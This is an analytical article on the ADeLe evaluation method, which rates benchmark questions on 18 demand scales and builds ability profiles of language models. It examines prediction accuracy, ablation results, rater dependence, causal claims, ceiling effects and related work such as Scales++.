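With a = 4, a slope of 1 gives an ability of 4.02, while a slope of 0.3 gives 4.88. A weak system that never reaches 50% also gets a positive ability. An ability of 4 therefore means only approximately that a system solves half the level 4 instances.

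### What the profiles showed

Many benchmarks do not match their descriptions. A set of civil service exam questions is described as a test of logical reasoning, but it also places substantial demands on almost every other scale. Three benchmarks for reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of levels that they can hardly distinguish between systems. Most benchmarks are at level 0 for social and spatial reasoning, so the battery provides little evidence about either.

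The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses such profiles to address conflicting reports about whether language models can reason. One small model, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.8% on the easy half of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. Whether someone concludes that the model can reason might depend on which score they saw. The levels for quantitative and logical reasoning cluster around 3 in the easy half and 4 in the hard half.

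The ratings explain the direction of this drop better than its size. On a standard logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise of one level would reduce a 61.8% success rate to about 37%. The model's own curve may be much steeper, or other demands that rise in the hard half, such as abstraction and atypicality, may account for the rest of the drop.

Among the 15 models, knowledge abilities depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, at identifying relevant information and at modelling other minds, although the last result relies on only about 300 instances. The two largest Llama models had similar profiles, which the researchers interpret as diminishing returns to size. However, that comparison doesn't isolate size, because the models also come from different releases (3.1 and 3.2).

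### Predicting success on unfamiliar benchmarks

The researchers trained three kinds of assessor to predict whether each of the 15 subjects would answer correctly. The first was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with the 18 levels and unguessability as inputs. The second was a random forest that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words in the question. For the third, they fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the text of the questions and the subject's results.

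They tested each assessor on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks absent from its training data, and on entire benchmarks absent from that data. Each cell below gives the AUROC followed by the calibration error. The averages give more weight to subjects with higher accuracy.

| Test | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
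| New tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels were no better than the fine-tuned model at separating successes from failures, but they gave more accurate probabilities. Their advantage grew on unfamiliar material. The figures for demand levels in the *Nature* supplement match those in the preprint to within about 0.002.

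The embedding-based assessor did worse than chance on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The way the test combines benchmarks could cause this. Suppose a subject solves 90% of one benchmark and 30% of another of equal size, and an assessor that can't tell questions apart forecasts each benchmark from the subject's average on the other. It gives the easy questions 0.3 and the hard ones 0.9, so its AUROC over the combined set is 0.19. With more benchmarks, leaving out a hard one still raises the average of the rest slightly, and leaving out an easy one lowers it. The fine-tuned model is therefore a more informative comparison for new benchmarks.

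The same example shows how AUROC can be high on familiar tasks even when the assessor can't distinguish between two questions from the same benchmark. If it forecasts each benchmark's own average, 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, its AUROC is 0.81. The AUROC of 0.84 for demand levels probably also partly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Calculating AUROC within each benchmark would show how well the levels distinguish individual questions.

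Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, describes the result as about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC, which was 0.88 on familiar tasks, 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions were correct.

Training and testing the random forest on demand levels took four seconds for one subject on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. But each new question needs 18 ratings from a large language model, which writes out its reasoning for each one. For a short question, producing these ratings may take more compute than letting the subject answer. That matters little to an auditor, but it could cancel out a router's savings.

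### How much of the prediction comes from the explanation?

The random forest doesn't use the ability profile. It learns from a subject's results which combinations of levels tend to go with failure, and those combinations may not fit the explanation that the subject failed because an ability was too low for a demand. Accurate forecasts therefore show that the levels contain useful information, but they don't confirm the profile.

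The supplement includes several tests that help to separate the two. The table gives average AUROCs, again weighted by the subjects' accuracy. (Two captions in the supplement seem to swap new tasks and new benchmarks, so the row for a single difficulty rating follows the comparison figures in those captions.)

| Information given to the random forest | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
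|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 measures | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The six most useful measures | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Atypicality, volume and unguessability don't measure reasoning or knowledge, but on familiar tasks these three scales by themselves provide about 70% of the full set's improvement in AUROC over chance. Leaving them out lowers AUROC by only 0.01 or 0.02, because questions that need more knowledge and reasoning also tend to be longer and more unusual. AUROC alone can't show whether a subject failed because a question was long or because it needed difficult reasoning.

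For the last row, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this rating did about as well as the fine-tuned model and only 0.05 worse than all 19 measures. Much of what carries over to unfamiliar benchmarks seems to be a general sense of difficulty, which doesn't explain why a system fails. The detailed scales still improve predictions there, and they help more on familiar and new tasks.

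A more direct test uses the abilities themselves. For each scale, the supplement's "algebraic assessor" subtracts the demand from the ability and converts the gap into a probability with the same formula as the Rasch model. It then combines the 18 probabilities and the chance of guessing correctly, using

forecast = (average of [probability^r])^(1/r)

An r of 1 gives the ordinary average, and values close to 0 give the geometric mean, which gives more weight to low probabilities. Of the three values the researchers tried, 0.25 worked best, with an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.84 and 0.01 for the forest on familiar tasks. The 0.76 may be too high, because the supplement describes no held-out data for this test and the abilities come from the same battery. It is also barely above the 0.74 that a trained forest got from atypicality, volume and unguessability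 alone.

The formula also conflicts with the explanation it is meant to express. In one example, the preprint predicts that a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will fail an instance with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its second ability is too low. The gaps between ability and demand give probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. With r at 0.25 and the guessing term left out, the formula combines these into a 57% chance of success. Multiplying them, as a measurement layout does when every ability is essential, gives 7%. But with 18 scales, multiplication would give a system with a 95% chance on each scale only a 40% chance overall.

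The profile therefore ranks questions moderately well but does not yet give reliable probabilities. A further test would be to give the algebraic assessor another system's profile. If GPT-4o's profile predicted o1's failures as well as o1's own did, the forecasts would depend on the questions' demands, and the differences between the profiles would not be improving them.

### Has anyone shown that a low ability causes failure?

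The preprint calls its explanations "causal" and suggests that users could ask what would happen if a demand fell or an ability rose. But it estimates abilities from which questions a system fails, and those questions differ in many ways at once. The scale for forming concepts and abstractions correlates above 0.8 with two other scales. A question at level 4 for both abstraction and logical reasoning counts towards both curves, because neither demand is higher. If a system fails that question because it lacks logical reasoning, it will also appear weak at abstraction.

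The researchers reply that even a correlation of 0.8 leaves some instances where one demand is high and the other low, and that future versions of the battery could include more of them. These would help just as separate navigation and memory tasks helped to diagnose the agent in the arena. Some scales currently have little evidence to support them. For example, among instances where spatial reasoning was the highest or joint highest demand, failures weren't more common at higher levels.

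RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one part that asks for a numerical answer and another that asks for the steps of a proof. Models did worse on the proofs, and the RIMO paper concluded that they were weak at mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, however, the proof part demands only slightly more reasoning, while its demands for verbal expression and critical thinking rise more. The lower scores may therefore be due more to those two demands than to reasoning, but the ratings can't establish this, because several demands and the grading method all changed together.

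An experiment could change one demand at a time. A researcher might take a physics problem that needs level 4 knowledge and add definitions that reduce this to level 2, while leaving the reasoning the same. For a system with a knowledge ability of 3 and a slope of 1, the curve predicts that success should rise from 27% to 73% if nothing else limits it. A rise of about that size across many such pairs would justify calling the explanation causal. The forest's forecasts could still be as good as before even if success didn't rise that much.

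### Does the ability depend on the mix of questions?

Repeating hard questions doesn't change a system's estimated ability, because the success rate at each level stays the same, but changing the mix of questions within a level can. Suppose a system solves 60% of the level 4 science questions that need little reasoning, and 30% of those that also need level 4 reasoning. If the first kind makes up 80% of the level 4 science questions, the success rate at that level is 54%. If it makes up 20%, the rate is 36%, and the system's estimated knowledge of science falls even though its actual knowledge hasn't changed.

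According to the supplement, dominant slices depend on how the scales are correlated in the battery. The profiles barely changed when most instances with near-duplicate demand levels were removed, leaving 6,179. This suggests the profiles are stable, but the remaining instances come from the same 20 benchmarks. A harder test would estimate each ability twice, from two sets of benchmarks with none in common.

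ADeLe estimates each system's abilities from that system's results alone, so adding a new model can't change the estimates for the others, as it can with item response theory. This makes profiles from different years easier to compare, as long as the battery, the rubrics and the rater stay the same.

### Changing the rater

GPT-4o supplied the ratings and was also the most predictable of the 15 subjects. This could mean that the scales partly record what is hard for GPT-4o in particular, so the researchers repeated the ratings with two other models.

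| Rater | Agreement with human consensus | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o was still the most predictable subject on familiar tasks with either of the new raters. It was also no more likely to fail questions on which its ratings differed from the human consensus. So prediction doesn't seem to depend on using GPT-4o as the rater, though a much weaker rater makes it somewhat worse.

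The explanation depends more on the rater than the prediction does. If a new rater rated every question half a level higher, a retrained forest would make exactly the same forecasts, but every ability would rise by about 0.5. Individual ratings can also be badly wrong. GPT-4o rated a question on the results of fertilisation at level 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human consensus was 0. A forest can tolerate occasional errors like this, but they would mislead someone who uses the rating to explain a particular failure.

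### When models outgrow the scale

The preprint reports that the best models still had success rates well above zero at level 5, the top of the scale. Some abilities are above 5, so they come from extending the curve beyond the data. Suppose a model solves 80% of instances at level 3, 75% at level 4 and 70% at level 5. A straight line through the log-odds crosses 50% at level 8.1. If the model had solved 72% at level 5, the line would cross at 9.2. With 700 instances at that level, a two-point difference is about one standard error. The artificial point at level 20 limits such swings only by assuming that success has ended by that level.

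Predictions were also less reliable for models that reason at length. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. That shortage affects systems more capable than o1 even more, so 0.71 is probably a better guide for them than the overall average of 0.75.

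They propose a second rubric that would divide the "5 or more" group into levels from 5 to 10, and a new battery with harder questions. Because weaker models would fail nearly all the new questions, their ability scores should change little. Atypicality may need more than an extended scale, because it reflects how likely a question was to have appeared in public sources when GPT-4o rated it, and later models may have trained on the same benchmarks.

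### Other uses of demand levels

Demand levels can also reduce the amount of testing needed. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses them to choose a few questions that represent a whole benchmark. Earlier methods used previous models' results to choose questions, and one needed 319 models to attempt every question first. Scales++ needs only 16 ratings per question, so it also works for a benchmark that no model has attempted.

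It groups questions with similar demands and picks one from each group. The new model answers these, and its results, weighted by group size, give a first estimate of its full score. A second estimate comes from curves that relate the model's success to each demand, as in ADeLe, and the final estimate is a weighted average of the two. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, testing 0.25% of the questions gave an average error of 3.2 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a 2% sample gave an error of 2.9 points.

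These results support the claim that the levels describe questions usefully. But an assessor has a harder task because it must predict single instances, whereas errors on individual questions can cancel out in a benchmark average. Bean and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate the levels from an open model's internal representation of each question. It rated the entire leaderboard in under 20 minutes. If its ratings are accurate enough to forecast single instances, they could remove most of the cost that makes demand levels impractical for a router.

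ADeLe's first version covers only text and includes few tasks in which an agent acts over many steps. The researchers suggest adding scales for robots and for systems that use images. *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the paper's secondary authors, proposes extending ADeLe to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The post suggests this could help test whether AI systems are safe.

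Propensities may need a different kind of curve from abilities. More ability never makes success less likely in ADeLe, but a propensity can help in one situation and hurt in another. Burden and colleagues' layout for the Animal-AI Olympics already included one such propensity, a preference for turning left or right. The layout multiplied this preference by the reward's position, so a preference for turning right raised the chance of success when the reward was on the right and lowered it when the reward was on the left.
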